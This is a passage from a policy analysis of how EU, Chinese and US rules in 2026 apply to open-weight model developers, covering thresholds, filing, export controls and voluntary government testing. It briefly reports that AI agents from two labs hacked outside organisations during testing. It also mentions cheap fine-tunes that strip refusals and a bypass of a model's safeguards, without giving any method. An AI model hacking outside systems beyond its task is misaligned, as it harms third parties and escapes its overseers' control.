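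The test also depends on the compute used to train the original model, which the modifier may not know. If the modifier cannot estimate it either, the Commission sets the limit at a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^22 operations for an ordinary model and 3.3 × 10^24 for one with systemic risk. For an ordinary model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, a third of the actual compute would be 3 × 10^24, about 90 times the substitute figure. At 10^18 operations per dollar, the substitution lowers the modifier's limit from $3 million to $33,000. The exemption makes it more likely that the modifier will lack the original figure, because it frees the original developer from preparing the documentation that would normally include it.

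The test is harder to apply to merging. The guidelines count the earlier training of both models when classifying the merged model, but don't specify whether that training is compute "used for the modification". If it is, a hobbyist who averages two equally large models has used compute equal to 100% of the original model's and becomes a provider. Otherwise, the hobbyist has no obligations, and it's possible that nobody has to notify the Commission even if the merged total passes 10^25. The second reading fits the Commission's reasoning better, because the Commission chose the one-third figure for modifications that use a significant amount of new data, but clarification would help the many people who publish merges.

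### Who answers for a group with no legal form

The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. A provider can be a person, a company, a public authority or "other body", so an unincorporated group can still be one. When a developer uploads a model to a site such as Hugging Face, the developer, not the site, is the provider.

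Under the guidelines, the provider of a model made by many people is usually the coordinator of the collaboration, though in some cases it might be the collaboration itself. In the volunteer group, the coordinator would probably be whoever organised the training run and controls the account that publishes the weights. That person could personally have to supply the copyright policy and data summary, and pay any fine for omitting them. The group could instead ask an existing nonprofit to commission the model and publish it under the nonprofit's name. The nonprofit would then most likely be the provider, but it would have to accept the risk.

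The volunteers may also fall outside the Act altogether. A model is on the market only if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not they charge for it. A group that sells nothing can argue that it has no commercial activity, much as it could under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Commission gave this argument some support when it disregarded research models from non-commercial developers in setting the 10^23 figure.

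But the guidelines also list uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market, and they do not explain when such an upload is non-commercial or whether it matters that a company donated the machine time. Since the two remaining duties are fairly light, a cautious group would probably do better to meet them than to rely on an untested argument.

A group outside the EU could also try to rule out distribution and use of its model there. If it does so clearly, a firm that builds the model into a product and brings that product to the EU becomes the provider instead. But a copyright licence with such a ban would not count as open source under the Act, and it would keep European volunteers from using the model.

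### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

The Act exempts open-source developers from paperwork because an open release already provides much of the same transparency. But if someone examines an open model and finds a dangerous ability, it is too late to stop the release. The Act therefore sets the same duties for open and closed developers of systemic-risk models.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has used or will use more than 10^25 operations. Because developers plan large training runs in advance, the notice will often be due before training begins. It includes the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and the method used to estimate it. The Act sets no waiting period after the notice and does not require an official to approve the release.

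The developer can argue in the notice that the model should not be classified this way, for example because it is less capable than the most advanced models. That standard rises as AI improves, which helps a small developer that has fallen behind. But the developer has the burden of proof, cannot rely on safeguards it plans to add, and must keep meeting its duties while the Commission considers the argument.

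A provider of a systemic-risk model must then test it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. It must also assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and its hardware, and report serious incidents. CSIS finds that the EU rules cover more models, risks and harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, than any current US state law. A nonprofit would therefore have more to test for in Europe than under those state laws. CSIS also notes that the Act itself does not require third-party evaluations.

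Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter calls for a standing framework for managing risk and a model report, which gives the AI Office the risk assessment and safeguards for each model. Developers who do not sign must show that their own methods are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point, and may receive more requests for information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, but Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

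The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a signatory to the Code must assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing resources. A large company probably has people in similar roles already. A nonprofit could ask for leniency under the EU's principle of proportionality, but assurance would mean little if the same person did the work and checked it.

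Some duties are also hard to apply to open-weight models. The Commission expects developers to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including while people use it, but does not explain in its guidelines how this applies to downloaded copies. SB 1047's final text at least limited its shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled.

The guidelines suggest that the nonprofit laboratory must consider cheap modifications in advance. They put duties on those who make large modifications, partly because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee the risks of such changes. This implies that the original developer should foresee the effects of small ones, such as a $1,000 fine-tune that removes the model's refusals. As under SB 1047, the laboratory would struggle to publish a seriously dangerous model lawfully, but the European rule's compute threshold is a tenth as high.

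### The three developers under the Act

The volunteer group estimates that it trained its model with 2.3 × 10^24 operations, which is 23 times the threshold for a general-purpose model but well below the systemic-risk threshold. Even if the estimate were 30% too low, the true figure would be only about 3 × 10^24. Any further training by the group would count toward the systemic-risk threshold, because the Commission treats a developer's later training as part of the same model, but the group would need another 7.7 × 10^24 operations to reach it. If the Act applies to the group at all and the group publishes the model on free terms, it must provide a copyright policy and a training-data summary.

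The nonprofit laboratory's model was trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, 12 times the systemic-risk threshold. Every duty in the table applies to the laboratory, though it needs a representative only if it is based outside the EU. It could argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced, but the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, which would weaken that argument.

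The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any organisation with a turnover below €500 million. A company with €100 million in revenue and a nonprofit with almost none therefore face the same maximum, although the Commission can set a lower fine. Under SB 53, the laboratory would face no civil penalty.

The fine-tuner has no obligations under the general-purpose rules. To become a provider, the fine-tuner would have to use more than a third of the laboratory's 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is 4 × 10^25 and would cost about $40 million. The project used 10^21, or one part in 40,000 of that. If the laboratory had kept its compute secret and the fine-tuner could not estimate it, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10^24, still more than 3,000 times what the project used.

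### How developers argued for the exemption

The European Parliament's draft of the Act, adopted in 2023, would have placed much heavier demands on volunteers. It exempted open-source AI components in general but expressly excluded foundation models, the draft's term for what became general-purpose models. *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models*, a paper from Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, objected that the draft treated a new base model and a small fine-tune alike. It argued that a company with a compliance department could perhaps meet the duties, but that independent researchers and everyday developers probably could not.

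The company proposed three main changes. The law would cover only models above a certain level of capability and versatility. Sharing a model for free would not count as placing it on the market unless the sharing was part of a commercial activity. The main duties would apply only to models used, or intended for use, in high-risk systems such as those the Act regulates most strictly.

The final Act and guidelines adopted some of this. They leave out narrow models and nearly all fine-tunes, and they give open-source models a partial exemption. They did not adopt the idea of regulating models mainly by their use, and the Act's wording on free sharing is less clear than the company wanted. The preamble to the Parliament's draft said that putting open-source components in open repositories should not count as placing them on the market, but the guidelines list an upload as an example of placing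 a model on the market.

Regulating AI by how it is used would have helped volunteers most, because a group that releases a model for research would rarely have had any legal obligations. But such a rule would not cover a model that can help people make weapons, because someone can misuse the model without building a high-risk product.

The exemption is arguably also too wide. It depends on the model's copyright licence and whether the developer charges for it, not on the developer's size. Alibaba could claim it for any model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations and released on free terms, although it could easily afford the documentation. Firms that build on such a model then lose a right to information about its training and limitations, which small firms are the least able to work out themselves. Limiting the exemption to small developers would address this without affecting volunteers.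 However, the AI Office can download and test an open model without permission, and it can still designate the model as a systemic risk.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can now also demand information, evaluate models, order safeguards, and have a model recalled from the market. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers. Developers of systemic-risk models were also asked about their safety duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

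The best-known cases involve closed models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026) explains in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents during testing, because it exempts research before a model reaches the market. The answer matters even more for open-weight models, because the Commission can act on a hosted model after release but can act effectively on an open one only before release.

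A recall has the same weakness, since it could remove only the copies of an open model that are still online. In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

The AI Office is unlikely to pursue volunteers first. Soares reports that it has 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI urged it to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Small developers can still come to its attention. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a channel for firms to report the developer of a model they build on. A firm could use it to complain that a volunteer group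 had published no training summary.

### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies as Regulation 2026/1744. Its main changes concern AI systems, the finished products built on models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists later deadlines for high-risk systems, new bans and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office.

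The Omnibus appears to have left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged. The Commission's announcement, issued a week after the amendments took effect, restates the requirements for documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary, and the additional duties for systemic-risk models. Your AI Reference's *EU AI Act omnibus political agreement* also reports that the May deal did not amend the core duties.

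One of the new bans could still affect people who publish image models. Since December 2, 2026, it has prohibited systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, the ban also covers systems not designed for this if they foreseeably and reproducibly make such images without "significant technical modification" and lack adequate safeguards. A volunteer who publishes an image generator as a ready-to-use application would need to take the ban seriously. It is less clear how the ban applies to someone who publishes only weights, or whether a cheap fine-tune that removes the safeguards would count as a significant modification.

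The Commission can separately change the systemic-risk threshold without a new law. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and governments had called for an update because tens of models would soon pass 10^25 operations. The Commission had not committed to one, although LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year. Raising it to 10^26 would let the volunteer group train a model with more than 40 times as much compute and keep the exemption. The nonprofit laboratory, at 1.2 × 10^26, would still have to meet every duty.

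## China: government filing alongside widespread open release

China has required government clearance for public AI chatbots since August 2023. Over the same period, Chinese companies have published many of the world's most widely used open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen family. They could publish weights without clearance because the requirement applies only to offering a service to the public. In October 2026, the government proposed export rules that would add a step before publication for the largest models.

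### Filing a public service

The duty to get clearance comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies on July 10, 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). Article 17 applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any public chatbot. The provider must assess the service's security and file the results with the CAC.

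Despite its name, filing works like a licence for these services. The provincial office of the CAC examines the papers and tests the model, then passes the case to the CAC in Beijing, which publishes a list of accepted services. The Measures set no deadline. Their filing procedure comes from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which give officials 30 working days once the papers are complete, but the extra testing of language models has often stretched the process to months.

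China's cybersecurity standards committee described the tests in a February 2024 technical document that has since become a national standard. Under the 2024 document, the provider had to check at least 4,000 samples of its training data by hand, and no more than 4% of those samples could contain prohibited material. The provider also needed a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a separate set that it should answer.

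Volunteers could do some of this work, since reading 4,000 samples at a minute each takes about 67 hours. But the tests focus on what a chatbot tells its users, such as politically forbidden or discriminatory content, and show little about whether someone could use the weights to build a weapon.

### Publishing weights or offering a service

Article 2 limits the Measures to using generative AI "to provide services" to the public within mainland China. The law firm Han Kun (2023) notes that this leaves out research and internal use. On this reading, uploading a weight file without running it for the public is not providing a service, so a volunteer can publish a model of any size without approval. The Measures do not mention weights, but the number of filings supports this reading. The CAC had accepted 302 services in total by the end of 2024, fewer than the number of new Qwen derivatives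 published worldwide every two days in 2026.

The duty to file begins when a developer offers the model through a public chat page in China. The Measures include individuals in their definition of providers, so a hobbyist who adds a free public demo to a project could need the same clearance as Alibaba.

A small developer can avoid most of this work by building on a model that the CAC has already accepted. An app that calls such a model directly, for instance through Alibaba's programming interface, needs only a simpler registration with the local cyberspace office. Local offices registered 105 apps and features this way in 2024. Someone who downloads a filed model, fine-tunes it and hosts the result would probably need a full filing, because the app no longer calls the model that officials tested.

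Later laws have done little to settle the legal position of open models. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, promote AI research and call for closer monitoring of risks, but set no rules for open-weight models. In 2024, scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a model AI law, which has no legal force. It would reduce or waive liability for some free, open-source releases and require a permit for AI intended for any use on a list of sensitive uses.

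### What the Chinese example proves

Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-source model in the world when it came out in July 2026, according to 科技日报's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026). China's record therefore shows that open release can survive in a country where the government approves AI products. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of requiring a licence to release weights, because China had no such requirement when these models came out.

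The record also contains little about volunteers. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and the other well-known publishers are companies, and those that run public chatbots in China have to go through the filing process anyway. The companies also have commercial reasons to publish that a volunteer group lacks. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that open release attracts investment and talent, and may bring in cloud customers. It also suits companies that cannot get enough advanced chips to serve every user while training their next model.

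The government may still have had a say, even without a formal licence. Webster observes that Beijing could stop companies from releasing weights "through legal or other means", and infers that officials did not see Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 as an unacceptable risk. Companies that meet regulators regularly can find out what officials will tolerate, but a volunteer group has no such contacts and would have to guess.

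The filing rules may also affect open weights indirectly. A company that wants to use one model for both a Chinese chatbot and an open release has a reason to train it to pass the tests first. Webster notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights at release.

### Signs of a change in policy

In July 2026, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss new export limits. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* described options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, but stressed that officials had decided nothing.

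On July 17, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Some observers took this as a commitment to open weights, but Webster disagreed because Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thought the government wanted both openness and control and had not yet decided how to balance them.

Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for Beijing to restrict releases than fear of political dissent, though American and British government testers had found that recent Chinese models lagged significantly in offensive cyber ability. He doubts that dissent would be the reason because the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, and anyone who used one to reach a large Chinese audience would still have to get past identity checks and surveillance.

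### The export proposal of October 2026

On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). The draft partly fits Webster's guess about cyber risks, since it would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of AI-assisted methods for finding software flaws.

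Other parts of the draft serve more to keep valuable technology under Chinese control. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, links the policy to Manus, a maker of AI agents that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026.

Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to export a large model that meets any one of three conditions. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) lists them as at least 10^26 operations of training compute, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. A developer can work out the first two before training but can only guess at the third. A model could fall out of the top ten while its developer was preparing the release.

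The draft treats open release favourably. Technology that is already public is outside the controls, so developers can go on sharing Kimi K3. New open-source releases would get automatic licences. In a question-and-answer session published by 央视新闻 as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry said that exporters in such cases could generally go ahead as soon as they reported. The controls would still not cover use of a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface, but they would cover installing an unpublished restricted model on a customer's servers abroad.

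| What a developer in China does | 2023 service rules | October 2026 export proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a chatbot for the public in China | Security assessment and filing | No duty |
| Lets people abroad use a restricted model online | No duty | No duty |
| Publishes weights that meet none of the export conditions | No duty | No duty |
| Publishes new weights that meet one of them | No duty | Registration now, automatic licence later |
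| Installs an unpublished restricted model abroad | No duty | Registration now, licence later |

The registration duty took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the final list is in force. An exporter must state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what expected price. These questions suit a contract between two companies, but someone who posts weights online has no named recipient or single destination and charges nothing.

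Registration has not stopped open releases so far. On October 22, the state broadcaster-affiliated account 玉渊谭天 reported in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases. If so, they needed six days at most. MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange on October 23, according to Token Runner. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4.

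These are well-staffed companies. According to the same post, officials consulted leading firms like them, along with research institutions and industry bodies, before publishing the draft, and the text reflects many of the firms' suggestions. Volunteers could send comments until November 15 but had no comparable part in the drafting.

An automatic licence is formally a release licence, although it requires little more work from the developer than a notice. The larger risk is that officials could later stop granting it automatically. The United States moved from licences to notices for encryption code in 2000, whereas China is adding a permission step where developers had been free to publish. According to The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, although it is not doing so.

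### The three developers under Chinese rules

If the volunteer group were in China, it could publish its model without a filing. The model's 32 billion parameters and 2.3 × 10^24 training operations are 1.6% and 2.3% of the levels at which its export would be restricted. It is also unlikely to rank among the world's top ten models. But the group would need to be careful about its training data. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data", and restrict exports of models of any size trained on "important data". It may be hard to tell whether a set of maps or medical records belongs to either class.

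Running a public chatbot would be much harder for the group than publishing the weights, because the group would have to prepare the assessment, pass the tests and wait. It could instead publish the weights and leave a company to run the service and handle the filing.

The nonprofit laboratory's model, at 1.2 × 10^26 operations, exceeds the compute threshold. A similar Chinese laboratory would currently have to register before publishing the weights, and would need an automatic licence once the draft became final. Neither step requires testing the model for dangerous abilities, so there would be less paperwork than under the EU's AI Act.

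The fine-tuner could publish without a filing under the 2023 Measures, but the export rules are less clear. The adapted model passes 10^26 operations only if the laboratory's original training counts. If the laboratory has already published its weights, they are outside the controls, which leaves only the fine-tuner's $1,000 of new work. Exempting the fine-tuner is the more sensible reading, but the ministry expects exporters to judge for themselves whether they have to register.

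A model's purpose could matter more than its size, because a fine-tuner in China who adapted even a small model to find software flaws might be exporting a restricted technology by publishing it. If the three developers were outside China, publishing their own models would not be an export from China, and the 2023 Measures would affect them only if they offered a service to the public in China.

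## The United States in 2026: voluntary review and an exemption for open models

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to let the government test their most capable models before release. Participation is voluntary, and a clause prevents the order from being used to create a licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Officials settled the details of the testing programme in August and left out open-weight models. That summer, some officials were also considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which many small developers build on.

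### The June order

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies to "covered frontier models". A model is covered if it does well enough on classified tests of its "advanced cyber capabilities", regardless of how much compute was used to train it. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop the tests, but the NSA's director decides which models are covered.

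Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building is likely to be covered. They can then give officials access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The 30 days end when those partners get the model, and the order does not limit how long the public then waits. The White House had postponed a nearly identical draft of the order in late May, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. That draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

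A capability test can exempt a large but harmless model, as Altman argued in 2023, but developers cannot run a classified test themselves. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that they may not know in advance whether a model is covered, and that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a briefing from another firm by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, advises developers to consider getting security clearances for their staff. Anthropic can do that, but a volunteer group with members in several countries almost certainly can't, and it may have nobody who can sign a confidentiality agreement with an intelligence agency.

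Under the licensing clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or "preclearance" for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. This wording clearly covers uploading weights. But the clause limits only what officials can do under that section. The order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and it also states that nobody can enforce the order in court. A developer who received a demand under export law could not use the clause as a defence.

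### What the government ordered Anthropic to do

Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to a small group of users and Fable 5 to the general public. The two models have the same underlying abilities, but Fable has more safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards in the weeks before launch. The company had therefore already done much of what the June order asks for.

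On June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any export or transfer of either model, including to any foreign person anywhere. That covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The letter did not tell Anthropic to shut the models down for Americans, but the company could not quickly tell Americans apart from foreigners.

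Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department fairly regularly sends such letters to chip companies, telling them that they need a licence to supply a particular customer. The department doesn't publish them. No previous letter had covered every foreigner.

Mayer Brown reports that the department relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's own regulations also let it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Reuters, which obtained the letter, reported that Lutnick cited this second risk, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's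 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026).

It is doubtful that those powers cover a chatbot. The department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user does not receive the code or underlying technology. Mayer Brown adds that Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

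The government worried that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had turned up only minor, previously known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. This is an argument about marginal risk. The company also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access. A letter of June 30 withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the episode lasted 18 days.

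### How voluntary the review is

After those 18 days, Anthropic said it would give federal authorities its frontier models before release to check for weaknesses, and would assign research teams to the government's concerns. Bove also cites a Politico report that officials had earlier asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

The evidence doesn't quite show that the government punished Anthropic for refusing a request. The department gave a security reason, and Just Security reports only speculation that officials singled Anthropic out because of an earlier quarrel with the Pentagon. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) also reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had already signed testing agreements with the Commerce Department in May.

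On June 26 another developer announced that it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if somebody found a safety problem afterwards (Ramkumar 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). Levi and colleagues find no penalty for not taking part, but they expect that companies that decline could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. Ropes & Gray expects voluntary standards to harden once enough companies follow them.

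Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the result a "de facto licensing regime". That is close to right for the few companies with the strongest hacking models. They can release a model without approval, but an agency can then use an untested power to cut off their foreign users overnight. Anthropic objected to the procedure. It thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with clear rules and a factual basis.

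The June letter would have worked differently on an open-weight model. It would have achieved very little if the nonprofit laboratory had already published the weights. If it had arrived the day before publication, the laboratory would have needed a licence to post the weights worldwide, because doing so would make them available to foreigners. Nobody has tested whether such a letter could override the usual exclusion for published material.

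The laboratory would also have a weaker substantive case than Anthropic. Anthropic could point to monitoring and to safeguards that were hard to defeat, but anyone can retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing requests. If the standard required safeguards that nobody could bypass, every capable open model would fail, and the laboratory's only real defence would be that people could already get the same abilities elsewhere.

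### The August framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary programme. On August 4 officials presented the design at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. They did not publish it, so the description below relies on accounts from people briefed on it.

According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model must now be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Ramkumar's sources said the relevant capabilities were cybersecurity and hacking, and expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google most. SpaceX and Meta might fall outside it.

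During the 30 days, a company would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access. Officials from several agencies would review it. They asked for models as close to release as possible, so a developer would be waiting with a nearly finished product.

The framework exempts open models, and Axios reports that it also contains a sentence ruling out any reading that would restrict open models after release. Ramkumar presents the exemption as part of an attempt to make AI safer without slowing innovation. According to TechCentral.ie, the exemption is probably meant to help the United States compete with China.

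Chinese companies were also unlikely to volunteer. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). That explains why the framework omits Chinese models, but not why it omits American ones.

The obvious objection is that the government reviews closed models, which a company can still withdraw, but exempts open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) argues that a model's risk does not go away because people can download it, and expects the exemption to become harder to defend as open models catch up with closed ones. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, raises a different objection, writing on LinkedIn that a voluntary framework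 for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies.

The exemption makes some sense while open models lag behind closed ones, because tests of closed models can then give officials early warning, like the monitoring NTIA recommended in 2024. That reasoning fails once an open model reaches a capability before closed models do, or at about the same time, and the framework as reported has no step for that case.

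Officials seem to have noticed this. The day after the meeting, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials had told companies the exemption might not last. A week later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) described preparations to bring powerful open-weight models into the testing. According to 凤凰网's summary of a WIRED report, the proposal would bring an open model under the framework once it matched the frontier abilities of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

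The motive was partly commercial. Some officials worried that if only closed models could earn something like official approval, businesses would avoid open ones even when they were cheaper, and American companies would stop making them. The same officials conceded privately that a 30-day test could also hold back open developers.

### Small developers and an unpublished rulebook

Smaller laboratories also worried about approval. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, found that some companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model for review, or what would follow if they did. Some thought being left out was worse than being included, because customers might prefer "government-approved" closed models. Others thought being left out would help companies trying to catch up.

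The exemption is plainly better for volunteers than inclusion, because they have few corporate customers to lose and could not easily run a high-security site. The framework's secrecy is more of a problem, because developers can't prepare for a rule they haven't read. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and describes a coalition from left and right asking the White House to publish the text. The White House still hadn't published it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

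Officials said the secrecy was necessary for national security and because the framework was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the tests, but told Mitchell there was none for hiding how the programme works. He seems right, because publishing the definition of a covered model, the deadline and the treatment of derivatives would not reveal how the NSA measures hacking skill.

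Based on reports from August, none of the three invented developers has to do anything. The volunteer group and the fine-tuner publish open weights, and neither is likely to have a model with leading cyber abilities. The nonprofit laboratory is exempt as long as it publishes its weights. It might temporarily lose the exemption if it followed the cautious advice to offer the model through a server first, because the model would look much like a closed one during those weeks.

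If the government extends the framework, it would affect only the laboratory, which could still decline to take part. If the laboratory accepted, most of its staff and all of its outside collaborators would be unable to work freely on the model for up to 30 days, and it would need a secure place to keep the model. It would also have to agree on what happens if the testers find a problem. A company with a closed model can add a filter or restrict some customers, but the laboratory would have to retrain the model, give up publishing it, or publish against the government's advice.

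The fine-tuner's position would depend on one sentence that nobody outside the briefings has read in full. If the framework leaves open models alone after release, anyone who adapts one should be free to share the result. But a person who fine-tuned the laboratory's model to find software flaws might push it past the cyber threshold, and officials could reasonably call that a new model.

### The July letter

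In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close enough to the best American models to alarm Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over what he called theft through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). On July 24, four days after reports that the administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models, 25 companies published a letter defending open weights. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that the letter never mentions China.

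Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mozilla were among those that signed the first version. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By August the list had more than 250 names. Most are companies that make, host or use models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. A few are closer to volunteer and community developers, such as EleutherAI, which began as a volunteer group, and Nous Research and Prime Intellect, which train models over the internet.

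The main argument in the version hosted by Microsoft is about competition. Open weights let a hospital or a startup adapt a good model instead of training one, keep its own data and avoid depending on a single supplier. The signatories also argue that relying on a few closed models is a safety risk, because each model is a single point of failure that intruders could breach or that could break in ways outsiders don't notice. They ask the government to fund computing and shared datasets for researchers and startups, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also want lawmakers to treat distillation as a normal technique and to pursue only unlawful copying.

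The letter welcomes evaluation and red teaming, and asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That last phrase is the weak point, because if regulators must wait until an open model has demonstrably hurt somebody, the file will already be on thousands of machines when they act. The signatories do not say what evidence, short of a disaster, would justify holding a model back.

### Anthropic's answer and the charge of a ban by other means

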